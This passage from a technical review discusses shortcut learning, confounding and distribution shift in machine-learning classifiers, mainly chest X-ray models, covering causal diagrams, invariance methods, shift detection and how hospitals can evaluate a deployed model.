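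| Poverty maps | Wealth affects roofs and roads, as a programme may | The programme changes wealth or the image | No, though P(X∣Y) may | Prediction bias | Rescale, or survey villages in the trial |
| Forest biomass | Location affects predictors, biomass and choice of plots | Nothing in the same region; unrecorded conditions elsewhere | Near the plots, roughly; not in a new region | Distribution shift | Reweight the test score; survey new plots |

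The usual terms for these failures are a poor guide to fixing them. Researchers described both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 failures as confounding, but reweighting by hospital can help with the first and would require dividing by zero in the second. "Distribution shift" applies to every row in which the target differs from the training data, whether the developer needs new weights, new labels or new images.

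The labels name different kinds of thing, so all of them can apply to one failure. Confounding and selection describe how data arose. Distribution shift is a difference between two distributions, whatever its cause. Shortcut learning describes a trained model in relation to a target. With the COVID-19 films, selection linked the source to the diagnosis, films from elsewhere followed a different distribution, and the networks relied on marks that no longer predicted the diagnosis there.

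Shortcut learning, confounding and distribution shift can also occur separately. A change in disease prevalence makes a model's probabilities wrong even if the model uses only the lungs, which is shift without shortcut learning. A pneumonia network trained on confounded data keeps its pooled score as long as its hospitals don't change, which is confounding without shift. On the tissue slides, differences between medical centres caused classifier errors even though the researchers had balanced the cancers across centres, so the shortcut occurred without confounding or shift.

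### What the data allow and what a network learns

The fourth column of the table concerns the estimand, the quantity a model is supposed to estimate, but a network may learn something else. Even if P(Y∣X) is the same in source and target, the network can fail in the target because it learned an easier rule that fitted the training data well enough.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained networks on composite pictures. One half of each picture was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other was a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the output. This was still true with larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training.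 *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave networks several equally valid cues and found that they relied on them in a fairly consistent order, with colour ahead of orientation. In photographs of faces, ethnicity tended to be an easier cue than age.

Networks may also prefer a cue that predicts the label less well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how reliably a feature indicates the label separately from how easily a model can extract it. Linear models had little bias towards the easier feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training if

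β^s (2α − 1) > β^c,

where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger.

A network that starts slowly may not catch up later, even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) explains that this can happen because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, favours the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

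An invented example shows how this can happen. A classifier scores films by adding up weighted features, and its score for every training film must be on the correct side of zero by at least one point. A lung finding has the value +1 in every sick patient and −1 in every healthy one. A watermark has the value +3 or −3, and its sign matches the diagnosis on all but one training film. Each film also has a random noise pattern of strength 3, unrelated to the patterns on other films.

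A weight of 1 on the lung finding is enough. Weights of ¼ on the finding, ¼ on the watermark and ½ on the noise pattern of the one exceptional film are also enough. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first solution and 0.375 in the second. The smallest total gives the widest margin, so training moves towards something like the second solution. When a new sick patient has a misleading watermark, the finding contributes ¼ to the score and the watermark contributes −¾. The total is −½, so the classifier calls the patient healthy, even though P(Y∣X) has not changed.

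The strength of the preference depends on the amount of data and the training method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total length is the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each example. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a rule about the lungs takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per film under the shortcut and 0.08 under the lung rule, so the lung rule gives a shorter total only after about 2,550 films. More data helps in this case, but it can lead a model to rely on the unreliable cue if that cue is the more complicated one, as a scanner's signature might be. The theory predicts both effects, and networks followed the predicted sequence on the paper's partly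 synthetic benchmark.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which of two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights) did better depended on how bright a spurious pixel was. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used composite pictures like Shah's and steered networks towards either half by changing the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* retrained parts of networks on clean or skewed data and found that no single part was responsible for the shortcuts. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature and later layers mostly lost the useful ones, but the pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that a general fix looks unlikely.

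None of these preferences appears in a causal diagram, so a diagram can't predict which cue a network will rely on. It can show whether better training on the same data would be enough. Where P(Y∣X) transports, the source data contained the information the network needed, and a different loss or optimiser might help it use that information. For the COVID-19 collections, a learner with no preference for easy cues would also have gone wrong, because the relation in the data did not hold in the target.

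### Several diagrams for the same data

That reasoning requires a diagram, which data alone can't supply. Three structures fitted the invented table of 1,000 patients exactly. The problem arises even without selection, because "X causes Y" and "X and Y share a hidden cause" can imply the same independences among the observed variables, as Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) point out in *I-SPEC*.

Data from several environments, such as hospitals, sometimes narrow the choice of diagram. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives tests for how an attribute A, such as a watermark, came to be associated with the label Y across environments E. If Y is independent of E given A, the association came from selection. If not, but the image is independent of E given A and Y, the label causes the attribute. Otherwise the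 two have a common cause. These tests assume that someone has recorded every relevant attribute, that all the associated attributes arose in the same way, and that the features which determine the label are equally common everywhere. If the last assumption fails, as it would between most hospitals, the observed data can't distinguish the diagrams.

Subbaswamy and Saria keep every graph that fits the data. Their method learns from the data which arrows are certain. The developer then declares which mechanisms may shift, and the method accepts a predictor only if it is stable in every one of those graphs. The method is cautious and may reject predictors that would have worked. It also assumes that the data contain no coincidental independences, and it searches every subset of the features, so the number of subsets to search doubles with each added feature. They applied it to predicting deaths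 from patient records, where the variables already have names.

Developers also know things that the data don't show. For example, the people who assembled the COVID-19 collections knew that the infected and uninfected patients came from different places. Kaur and colleagues argue that finding out how one attribute became linked to the label is easier than drawing the full graph, and is enough for some repairs.

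Methods that do not use diagrams still rely on assumptions. Subbaswamy and Saria imagine a method that looks for relations that stay constant across several training hospitals. If those hospitals use different equipment but the same departmental protocols, the resulting model may depend on the protocols, and its developers could not know this until the model was used at a hospital with different ones.

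### Pixels are not variables

The diagrams in the seven groups of cases have nodes such as "drain" and "scanner". But a network builds its own features from pixels, and these may not correspond to any node.

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, address this for photographs that people have labelled. In their diagram, the image X influences the label Y because an annotator looks at it, and a hidden concept, such as "waterbird", influences both. The domain node points to the image, since backgrounds vary between settings:

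D → X ← concept → Y, and X → Y

Conditioning on the image opens the path from D to the label, so P(Y∣X) does not transport. Setting the image removes the arrow from D to the image, so P(Y∣do(X)) does transport. But Mao and colleagues also prove that images and labels alone cannot determine P(Y∣do(X)).

They therefore add assumptions. Each image must divide into factors the annotator uses and spurious ones, a network's representation R of the image must preserve the useful factors, and a second network must take those factors from R and the spurious ones from a separate image x′. Then

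P(y∣do(x)) = Σ_r P(r∣x) Σ_x′ P(y∣r, x′) P(x′).

In practice, the second network receives the image's representation along with small patches from other training images, and the method averages over many of those images. The patches contain colour and texture but little shape, so averaging should cancel the influence of the background.

On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 52.0% with ordinary training to 77.9%. The same network reached 71.6% in a single pass, without the averaging that the formula prescribes, so about three quarters of the gain came from the network's design. On drawings and other renditions of everyday objects, the gains over ordinary training ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points.

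Mao and colleagues' estimand, P(Y∣do(X)), is useful only where the image influences the label, as when an annotator grades building damage. The image does not influence a laboratory diagnosis, so in that case P(Y∣do(X)) is just the prevalence.

*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that the relation between a network's learned features and the label can change across domains even when P(Y∣X) is the same everywhere. Its example is a representation that adds up several yes-or-no features. In medical terms, suppose that at every hospital a patient with only finding A has a 90% chance of disease and a patient with only finding B has a 20% chance. A network that only counts findings represents both patients identically, so it discards the information that made the relation transportable. Among patients with one finding, the chance of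 disease is then 90% at a hospital that sees only A, 20% at one that sees only B, and anywhere in between at hospitals that see a mix.

They give a general test that works out which of the original variables a representation fixes exactly and which it only constrains, adds a node to the selection diagram for the constraint, and applies the standard transport procedure. The test needs a formula for the representation and a diagram of the variables that go into it, and nobody has such a diagram for a network that takes in a hundred thousand pixels.

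*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* applies causal abstraction, the study of maps between causal models at different levels of detail, to transport. It does so only at a single level of detail, where source and target already share the same variables. It does not find named variables in image pixels, although causal abstraction seems suited to that task.

This objection is largely right, but researchers can often partly answer it by editing the image instead of interpreting the network. They have swapped the markers on COVID-19 films, drawn ink beside moles and moved buildings between streets, and each experiment tested an arrow between named variables. If nobody has identified a trace, the diagram can only treat the image as one large variable. Any assumption, such as that P(x∣y) is the same at two hospitals, then has to hold for everything in the image.

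### Is invariance the right aim?

Many methods for generalising to new environments do not use a diagram. They aim to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for features for which the same classifier is best in all training environments, while VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that invariance is exactly the right test under two assumptions. The first is that any mechanism that is constant across the sources is also unchanged in the target, and the second is that no relation matches across the sources by coincidence. The first assumption allows the target to be identical to any one of the sources, which they consider unlikely if, for example, the sources are the US and Chinese economies and the target is India's.

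A diagram can permit the use of more features than invariant prediction does. In one of their simulations, the best invariant predictor could use only one feature. A transport formula that combined one factor from each of two sources could also use features that do not cause the label, and it predicted considerably better once the samples were large. Keeping only causal features can therefore reduce accuracy in the target, even when that accuracy is all that matters.

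Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues go further in *When Shift Happens* (2025), arguing that invariance is often the wrong aim. They consider a hidden common cause U of the features X and the label Y. If the distribution of U changes between environments, P(X), P(Y), P(X∣Y) and P(Y∣X) can all change at once, so a method designed for only one of these changes will fail.

They compared five methods on eight tabular datasets, on topics such as hospital readmissions and applications for food stamps, and tested each in an environment not used in training. They used three nested sets of features, ranging from only those that clearly cause the outcome to all available features.

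| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ordinary training) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (ordinary training) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst environment's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Ordinary training, with either XGBoost or a neural network, beat both invariance methods by a wide margin. The neural network is probably the fairer comparison, because XGBoost builds decision trees. Tuning may explain part of the margin, since these figures average five random choices of settings and VREx reached only 59.7% even in the environments it was trained on. The evidence for using every feature is weaker than the evidence against IRM, because nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, and adding the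 rest lowered accuracy slightly for three of the five methods.

Reddy and colleagues explain the results with a theorem. Let φ(X) be the features a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction, E the environment and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. When U affects both X and Y, they state that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y∣E) − I(φ(X); Y∣Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within each environment, and the second is the part of their information that the prediction does not use. No term rewards features for being the same across environments, which is why the recommendation is to learn relations specific to each one.

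The theorem is too strong as stated. When X causes Y, its proof assumes that conditioning on the label never reduces the information the features carry about the environment. Suppose the feature and the label always equal U. The feature then carries information about the environment, but adds none once the label is known. The right-hand side is too small by I(Y; E), the information the label carries about the environment.

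The evidence for hidden common causes in these datasets is also shaky. Reddy and colleagues infer them from finding all four kinds of shift, but several separate changes would produce the same pattern. For seven of the eight datasets, they estimate I(Y; E∣X) at between 1.9 and 2.1, when it can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label.

Their positive proposal still holds despite these problems. In a simulation, Y rose with X inside every environment, but a single line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Giving the model each environment's average X restored the correct direction, and adding a variable influenced by U improved the predictions further. Transport formulas already do something similar when they weight by the target's distribution of a common cause, as when a pneumonia model uses each hospital's base rate. The result is evidence against invariance as a universal aim, but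 not against the diagrams.

It also doesn't follow that an image model should use everything it can find. Survey designers choose columns that seem relevant, but an X-ray also contains traces of the scanner, the technician and the archive.

### Matching the constraint to the structure

Kaur and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor record of these methods, which is that developers apply one constraint to every problem. They derive the constraint that a model's features φ should satisfy with respect to a spurious attribute A:

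| How A became linked to the label Y | Constraint |
|---|---|
| No link | φ ⊥ A, and also φ ⊥ A∣Y |
| The label causes A | φ ⊥ A∣Y |
| A common cause | φ ⊥ A |
| Selection | φ ⊥ A∣Y |

They prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for every structure. If the features that determine the label are more common in some environments than in others, the constraints must also hold within each environment.

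One experiment used photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the type of toy. In new conditions, a model trained the ordinary way was 65.5% accurate, while one trained with the correct constraint, applied within each environment, was 85.4% accurate. Three incorrect constraints gave 72.7% to 79.7%, so even these helped in this experiment, though less. On Waterbirds, the researchers' method raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 66.0% to 84.5%, and the best of the 14 alternatives reached 78.5%. They knew which constraint was correct because they had built the shifts into the data. They also chose each method's settings using data that resembled the test environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown hospital wouldn't have.

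The table applies only to labels that the relevant features cause. Pneumonia instead causes the lung finding, so φ ⊥ A∣Y is a better constraint than φ ⊥ A, which the table would suggest because pneumonia and the scanner share a common cause. Requiring φ ⊥ A would weaken a useful feature, as matching embeddings across hospitals can.

### Removing a cue that has a name

A developer who knows the cue can try to remove it from the model's features. Müller and Berens tried this with chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They chose training films so that 95% came from men with fluid around the lungs or women without it. They then tested the models on films in which sex and disease were unrelated, and on films in which the association was reversed.

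The adversarial method penalises features from which a second classifier can predict sex. The other methods keep separate features for disease and for sex and penalise any dependence between them, measured by distance correlation or mutual information. Rebalancing repeats films of the rare combinations of disease and sex until all four combinations are equally common.

| Method | AUC, sex and disease unrelated | AUC, association reversed | Sex predicted from the disease features |
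|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods, and adding the adversarial penalty to it made the results worse. Müller and Berens's diagram gives sex and disease a common cause, but the strong association in their training set came from the way they chose the films. They selected films only by sex and disease, both of which they had recorded, so films of a given sex and diagnosis looked the same in the sample as in the archive. Rebalancing worked because restoring the proportions removes the bias that their selection introduced.

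The last column, where guessing gives 50%, is further evidence that encoding an attribute differs from relying on it. After rebalancing, the disease features still predicted a patient's sex correctly two times in three, yet reversing the association lowered the AUC by only 0.04.

On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue, rebalancing alone left more room for improvement. With the association reversed, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.98 when combined with distance correlation. Rebalancing had already broken the link between cue and label, so the remaining gap probably reflects which features were easy for the network to learn, although the scores for rebalancing alone varied considerably between training runs.

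This is a favourable test, because the researchers knew the cue, had a label for it on every film and had some films of every combination. Dataset II in the COVID-19 study does not include every combination. Müller and Berens also warn that a model that can no longer use one cue may rely on another.

### Bounds where no exact answer exists

Where no transport formula exists, partial transportability asks for the range of answers that fit the diagram and the data.

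In an earlier example, 62% of a hospital's unlabelled films show an opacity, which could mean that the disease is more common there or that a different scanner produces false opacities. Suppose that 80% of sick patients show the opacity, as in the source. Without information about the scanner or the prevalence, the chance that a patient with an opacity is sick could be anything from 0% to 100%. The hospital can narrow this range without any new patient diagnoses by testing the scanner on healthy volunteers. If 20% to 30% of them show false opacities, then between 64% and 70% of the hospital's patients must be sick, and a patient with an opacity has an 83% to 90% chance of being sick.

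*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* produces such ranges for causal effects when no transport formula exists or when there are no data from the target. The user specifies which mechanisms may shift and by how much. The method then learns a single map from the source model to the target that minimises the worst-case error across the permitted shifts, and converts the remaining error into an interval for each effect. In tests on simulated and ecological data, the intervals contained the true effect when the permitted shift was at least as large as the real one. Some intervals were too wide to be informative unless the user also specified the expected direction of the shift, which made them several times narrower.

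The learning algorithm covers linear models with named variables, so nobody can yet apply it to an X-ray classifier. The simpler calculation with the scanner is already usable, and how precise its answer must be depends on the decision. If the hospital raises an alarm when the chance of disease is above 50%, a range of 83% to 90% is enough to justify one for a patient with an opacity. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't show whether to raise an alarm, so the hospital would have to diagnose some of its own patients.

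## Evaluating a model that is in use

A hospital that uses a model can check it by diagnosing some of its patients, comparing this month's images with last month's, and asking staff how they took the images. A causal diagram helps the hospital decide which of these checks are worth doing.

A hypothetical product reads chest X-rays in emergency departments and moves films with suspected pneumonia to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its developers trained it on films from two hospitals, using only patients who had also had a CT scan, because CT gives a more reliable diagnosis. A third hospital has bought it.

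### From the target to the tests

The hospital should first write down which patients the product is for and at what stage of care it will be used. Here, it is for every adult X-rayed in the emergency department, before anyone has read the film. Staff use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to stand. Those patients already have a doctor's attention, so the product can help most with patients who walked in.

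The next step is the diagram:

pneumonia → lungs → film

pneumonia → too ill to stand → portable machine → film

too ill to stand → CT scan → S

The hospital then goes through the diagram and asks which mechanisms might differ from those at the first two hospitals.

| What may differ | Where it enters the diagram | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| How common pneumonia is | Domain node to pneumonia | Diagnose a random sample of patients |
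| Who gets the portable machine | Domain node to the machine | Score the product by machine and diagnosis |
| Detectors or image processing | Domain node to the film | Compare image features with those of the training films |
| What counts as pneumonia | Domain node to the label | Have one team relabel films from all three hospitals |
| Who had a CT scan in the training data | Sample-selection node | Diagnose some patients who would not normally get a scan |

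The last row needs a check even if the third hospital is identical to the other two. A film doesn't fully show how ill a patient is, so the path from pneumonia to S stays open. The developers' archive alone therefore can't give the right probabilities for patients who never had a scan.

Butler and colleagues proposed a similar procedure in March 2026. Its four stages are choosing what to predict and where, describing the causes, checking what is feasible, and choosing a method. The feasibility stage covers what a diagram leaves out, such as whether privacy rules allow a model to update itself with new patients' data. In one worked example, a model predicts which patients will have severe dementia in two years. Some clinics prescribe the drug donepezil only when symptoms are advanced and others at the first signs, so a prescription predicts a worse outcome in the first kind of clinic. Butler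 and colleagues would drop the prescription as a predictor and keep a biomarker, unless data from the new clinic are available for reweighting.

In Butler and colleagues' hospital readmission example, the correct weights depend on the target population. A specialist hospital admits only severe cases. Asthma and heart failure can each lead to admission, so among admitted patients, those with asthma tend to have milder heart failure, and a model learns that asthma is protective. Butler and colleagues would weight each patient by 1/P(admission), which recreates the general population. But they intend the model for a community hospital, which also sees only the patients it admits. The weight should therefore be the probability of admission to the community hospital divided by the probability of admission to the specialist one.

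### A good score at another hospital

Abdelsamea and colleagues observe that researchers in medical imaging still evaluate models mainly with scores such as AUC, which don't directly test causal validity. Suppose that the third hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients and finds that the product detects 84% of pneumonias and raises false alarms for 9.5% of the other patients, much as in the developers' own tests. The product has passed external validation, but its performance looks different when the same patients are grouped by machine.

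| Patients | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable machine | 160 | 152 (95%) |
| Pneumonia, standing | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No pneumonia, portable machine | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| No pneumonia, standing | 720 | 36 (5%) |

The overall figures are correct and will stay correct as long as the hospital's practices don't change. But they are nearly useless for judging whether the product helps patients who walked in, because it misses 60% of their pneumonias. If a new infection-control rule required staff to X-ray everyone in bed, false alarms could rise towards 50%. External validation missed the problem, as it can with chest drains, because all three hospitals use portable machines in the same way.

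Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that real benchmarks hide failures of this kind on a large scale. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell films with a finding from films without one, then tested them on 71,433 films from a Boston hospital. Models that were more accurate on the training collections were generally more accurate on the Boston films too, with a correlation of 0.86. Other researchers have taken this common pattern as a sign that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice.

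Salaudeen and colleagues then searched for a set of Boston films on which the pattern reversed. They chose the films using some of the models and checked the result on the others. On 55,000 films, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The positive trend must therefore come entirely from the other 23%. A hospital that bought the model with the best published score could get one that did better than other models on average but worse on most of the hospital's films.

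Any search for a reversal tends to find something, but chance and general difficulty don't explain this result, because random sets of films kept the strong positive correlation and the films that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. Spurious correlations might explain it, but so might a difference in labelling. If Boston labelled films by a different rule, a model that had learned the other hospitals' rule more exactly would also appear to make more errors there. The chosen films did differ from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices, so an auditor could examine those differences first. The search doesn't identify a cue, and a hospital can't run it on a single product because it requires training hundreds or thousands of models.

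Scoring the four groups in the table takes much less work, if someone has already identified the cue. Differences between the scores still don't prove that the model relies on the cue, because some groups may be harder to classify for other reasons. Pneumonia in patients who can stand may be milder and harder to see, and patients who can't stand often have other diseases that cloud the lungs.

### Changing the cue

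To show that the product relies on the machine, the hospital has to vary the machine and keep the lungs the same, much as Guo and colleagues moved buildings between streets. Its records may already contain this comparison, because some patients have one film taken in bed and another taken standing a few hours later, when their lungs have changed little. If the product raises an alarm for 50% of pneumonia-free patients on the first film and 10% on the second, most of the false alarms on the first film come from how staff took it. The result covers only patients who were soon well enough to stand, and it can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the patient's posture.

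A negative control can support the suspicion that a product relies on a shortcut. A chest X-ray can't show a broken ankle, but someone with a broken ankle can't stand for the film, so it may be taken in a different posture or on a different machine. If pneumonia-free patients with broken ankles get higher pneumonia scores than other pneumonia-free patients of the same age, the product is probably responding to the machine or the posture. If they don't, the hospital has learned less, because the product may still rely on a cue that ankle patients don't share.

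Covering part of the film is a popular alternative, but it is harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues tested it on models they had deliberately trained to detect fluid around the lungs using data where sex predicted the disease. For one model, covering the regions that seemed to carry the shortcut narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 7.3 percentage points when they located those regions from groups of similar films, but widened it by 3.2 points when they located them separately for each film. Covering a random eighth of the film lowered that model's accuracy by about six points. They call these tests inconclusive because the cover itself disturbs the model.

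Developers can also retrain the model so that it encodes the cue more or less strongly, as Brown and colleagues did with age, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't.

### Cues that nobody has named

All of these tests require a suspected attribute to test for, as does the audit method that Achara and colleagues published in August 2026. It compares the audited model with one trained to recognise the suspected attribute and one trained on balanced data. The method divides the image into a grid and ranks the squares by their influence on each model's output. If the same squares rank highly for the audited model and the attribute model, even after accounting for the balanced-data model, those squares probably carry the shortcut.

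The method also gives each group of similar images a risk score based on its error rate. When the researchers ranked new images by this score, the riskiest fifth contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors, so a reader with limited time could begin with those images. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns for sex lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs. The method is less suited to cues such as staining or scanner settings, which affect the whole image rather than a specific area.

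For unknown attributes, Achara and colleagues suggest first running a program that looks for groups of cases with many errors, then auditing each candidate. An older technique, SpRAy, groups the heat maps that explain a model's decisions, and a person then works out what each group has in common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used SpRAy's groups in place of true cue labels to choose among corrected models. On the Follicles dataset, choosing with the true labels picked out the model that generalised best, while choosing with SpRAy's groups was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one the researchers intended, but they couldn't check.

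An automatically discovered group is therefore a reason to look at the images and then change the suspected cue. For the imagined product, a radiologist might read 50 missed pneumonias and 50 false alarms and notice that most of the patients with missed pneumonias were standing, while most of those with false alarms were in bed. A radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains in a similar way.

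### Prevalence or a new detector?

Suppose the product starts raising alarms on 35% of films in January, up from 24%. Pneumonia may have become more common, or the hospital may have installed a new detector that makes healthy lungs look cloudy. These causes need different remedies, and adjusting the probabilities when the detector is the cause can make matters worse.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images without new labels. They compare recent images with a reference set from when the model was validated, using both the model's outputs and general image features from a separate network. If either comparison finds a difference, they estimate the new prevalence from the outputs and resample the reference set to match it. If the features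 then agree, they attribute the change to prevalence. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, and they compare the outputs further to test whether prevalence has also changed.

The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts created by resampling real data. With 500 new images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts on average. With 1,000 images, it was right 85% of the time when both prevalence and the images had changed. Monitoring the model's outputs alone would have been a poor substitute, since on chest X-rays this detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women.

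The method relies on the traces that a real detector usually leaves across the whole film, including parts that pneumonia doesn't affect. The earlier example, in which 62% of films showed an opacity, had no such traces because only the opacity was recorded, so a rise in disease and a faulty scanner produced identical unlabelled data. The method also assumes that pneumonia looks the same as before when it estimates prevalence. (The paper defines prevalence shift as leaving P(Y∣X) unchanged, but the correction requires P(X∣Y) to be unchanged.) If January's pneumonias come from a different virus and look different, the method should report a change in the images, and the hospital might blame the detector. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patients.

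### Attributing a drop in accuracy

With some labelled cases from the target, a hospital can find out how much each kind of change has cost. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the model's errors on the kinds of input that source and target have in common. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and give the most weight to cases it finds hard to place. Invented figures for the product show how the drop divides:

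| Inputs | Relation between input and label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 8% |
| Shared | Source | 10% |
| Shared | Target | 19% |
| Target | Target | 20% |

The error rate has risen by 12 points. Two come from the target having more of the difficult cases already present in the source, which reweighting might address. Nine come from a change in how the input relates to the label, which calls for new labels or adding a missing variable. The last point comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training, which calls for collecting more of them.

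In one test, a model that predicted employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Most of the drop occurred because the relation between the inputs and employment differed between the states. The researchers had left out education, which affects employment and also differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They also examined a model that classifies land use in satellite images. Its developers had trained it to make features from old and new images indistinguishable. This reduced the accuracy lost to changed features, but the relation between features and label became less stable, and the model did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

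X-rays need two adjustments. First, a network can often identify the hospital from almost any film. When it can, the two hospitals have no shared inputs, so the comparison has to use something coarser than the pixels, such as age, sex and type of machine. Second, a change in prevalence alone alters P(Y∣X) and would appear among the nine points. Cai and colleagues note that their method can use the label in place of the inputs. If only prevalence has changed, the error rates among sick patients and among healthy patients each stay the same, and the middle term in the label-based analysis is zero.

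Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, test each arrow from the domain node separately. For each variable, they reweight the data so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in source and target, then check whether the variable itself still differs. They applied this to a model that recognises skin conditions, trained on American patients and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the source data and 12.86 in the Colombian data. The two populations differed in patients' ages, in the frequency of three conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same condition, age and sex. The domain node therefore pointed to every variable in the diagram, so no single correction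 would have been enough.

Their second case shows what can happen when developers apply a correction anyway. A model that predicted long stays in general intensive care had an accuracy gap of about seven points between age groups. Adjusting its outputs reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but left a gap of 11.4 points in cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues warn that their tests can reveal problems but can't prove that a mechanism is stable, since a test on a small sample may miss a change.

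*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in accuracy among the mechanisms in a given causal diagram. In a test with coloured digits, the method attributed an ordinary model's entire drop in accuracy to the changed link between label and colour. It attributed almost no drop to that link for a model trained not to depend on colour, although that model lost accuracy when the digit became a less reliable guide to the label. The attribution therefore depends on the model as well as the shift, as it should when the aim is to find out what a particular model relies on.

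### Estimating accuracy from few labels

Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, for instance from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when a strong spurious correlation defines the subgroups. On subgroups without one, their predictions ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. These methods work worst where a shortcut is likely, so a hospital that suspects a shortcut needs diagnoses for some of its images to measure the model's accuracy.

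Which patients it diagnoses matters a good deal, because the product can influence the choice. Suppose that doctors order a CT scan for 90% of patients with an alarm and 10% of those without. Of the 200 patients with pneumonia in the earlier table, the product caught 168 and missed 32. About 151 of the first group and three of the second will have a scan. Among scanned patients, the product seems to have found 98% of pneumonias, when the true figure is 84%. An arrow now runs from the product's output to S:

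film → alarm → CT scan → S

If only the alarm affects who gets a scan, the hospital can correct this by dividing the number of pneumonias found in patients with and without an alarm by each group's chance of a scan. That gives 151/0.9 + 3/0.1, or about 198 pneumonias, of which the product caught 85%. Because there were only three missed cases among the 76 scanned patients without an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is wide, from about 67% to 96%. Scanning more patients without an alarm, chosen at random, would narrow it far more than scanning every patient with an alarm. Doctors also order scans because of symptoms, so the hospital would have to record symptoms and account for them when estimating each patient's chance of a scan.

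### When an alarm changes the outcome

A model can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a second version of the product predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within two days. When it is first installed, 40 of every 100 patients with an alarm would deteriorate under usual care. Doctors treat these patients early and prevent half of the cases, so only 20 in 100 deteriorate. The share of correct alarms then appears to have halved because the alarms led to effective treatment.

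film → alarm → early treatment → outcome

If the developers retrain on these records, the new version will learn that such films carry a 20% risk. It may then raise fewer alarms, so doctors will treat fewer patients early and more will deteriorate. Doctors need to know the risk under usual care, P(y∣x, do(usual care)), but the new records don't contain this for treated patients. Including treatment as an input helps only if the records also show why doctors gave it, since doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst. Withholding some alarms at random would allow the developers to estimate the risk under usual care, but this is hard to justify once early treatment is known to work.

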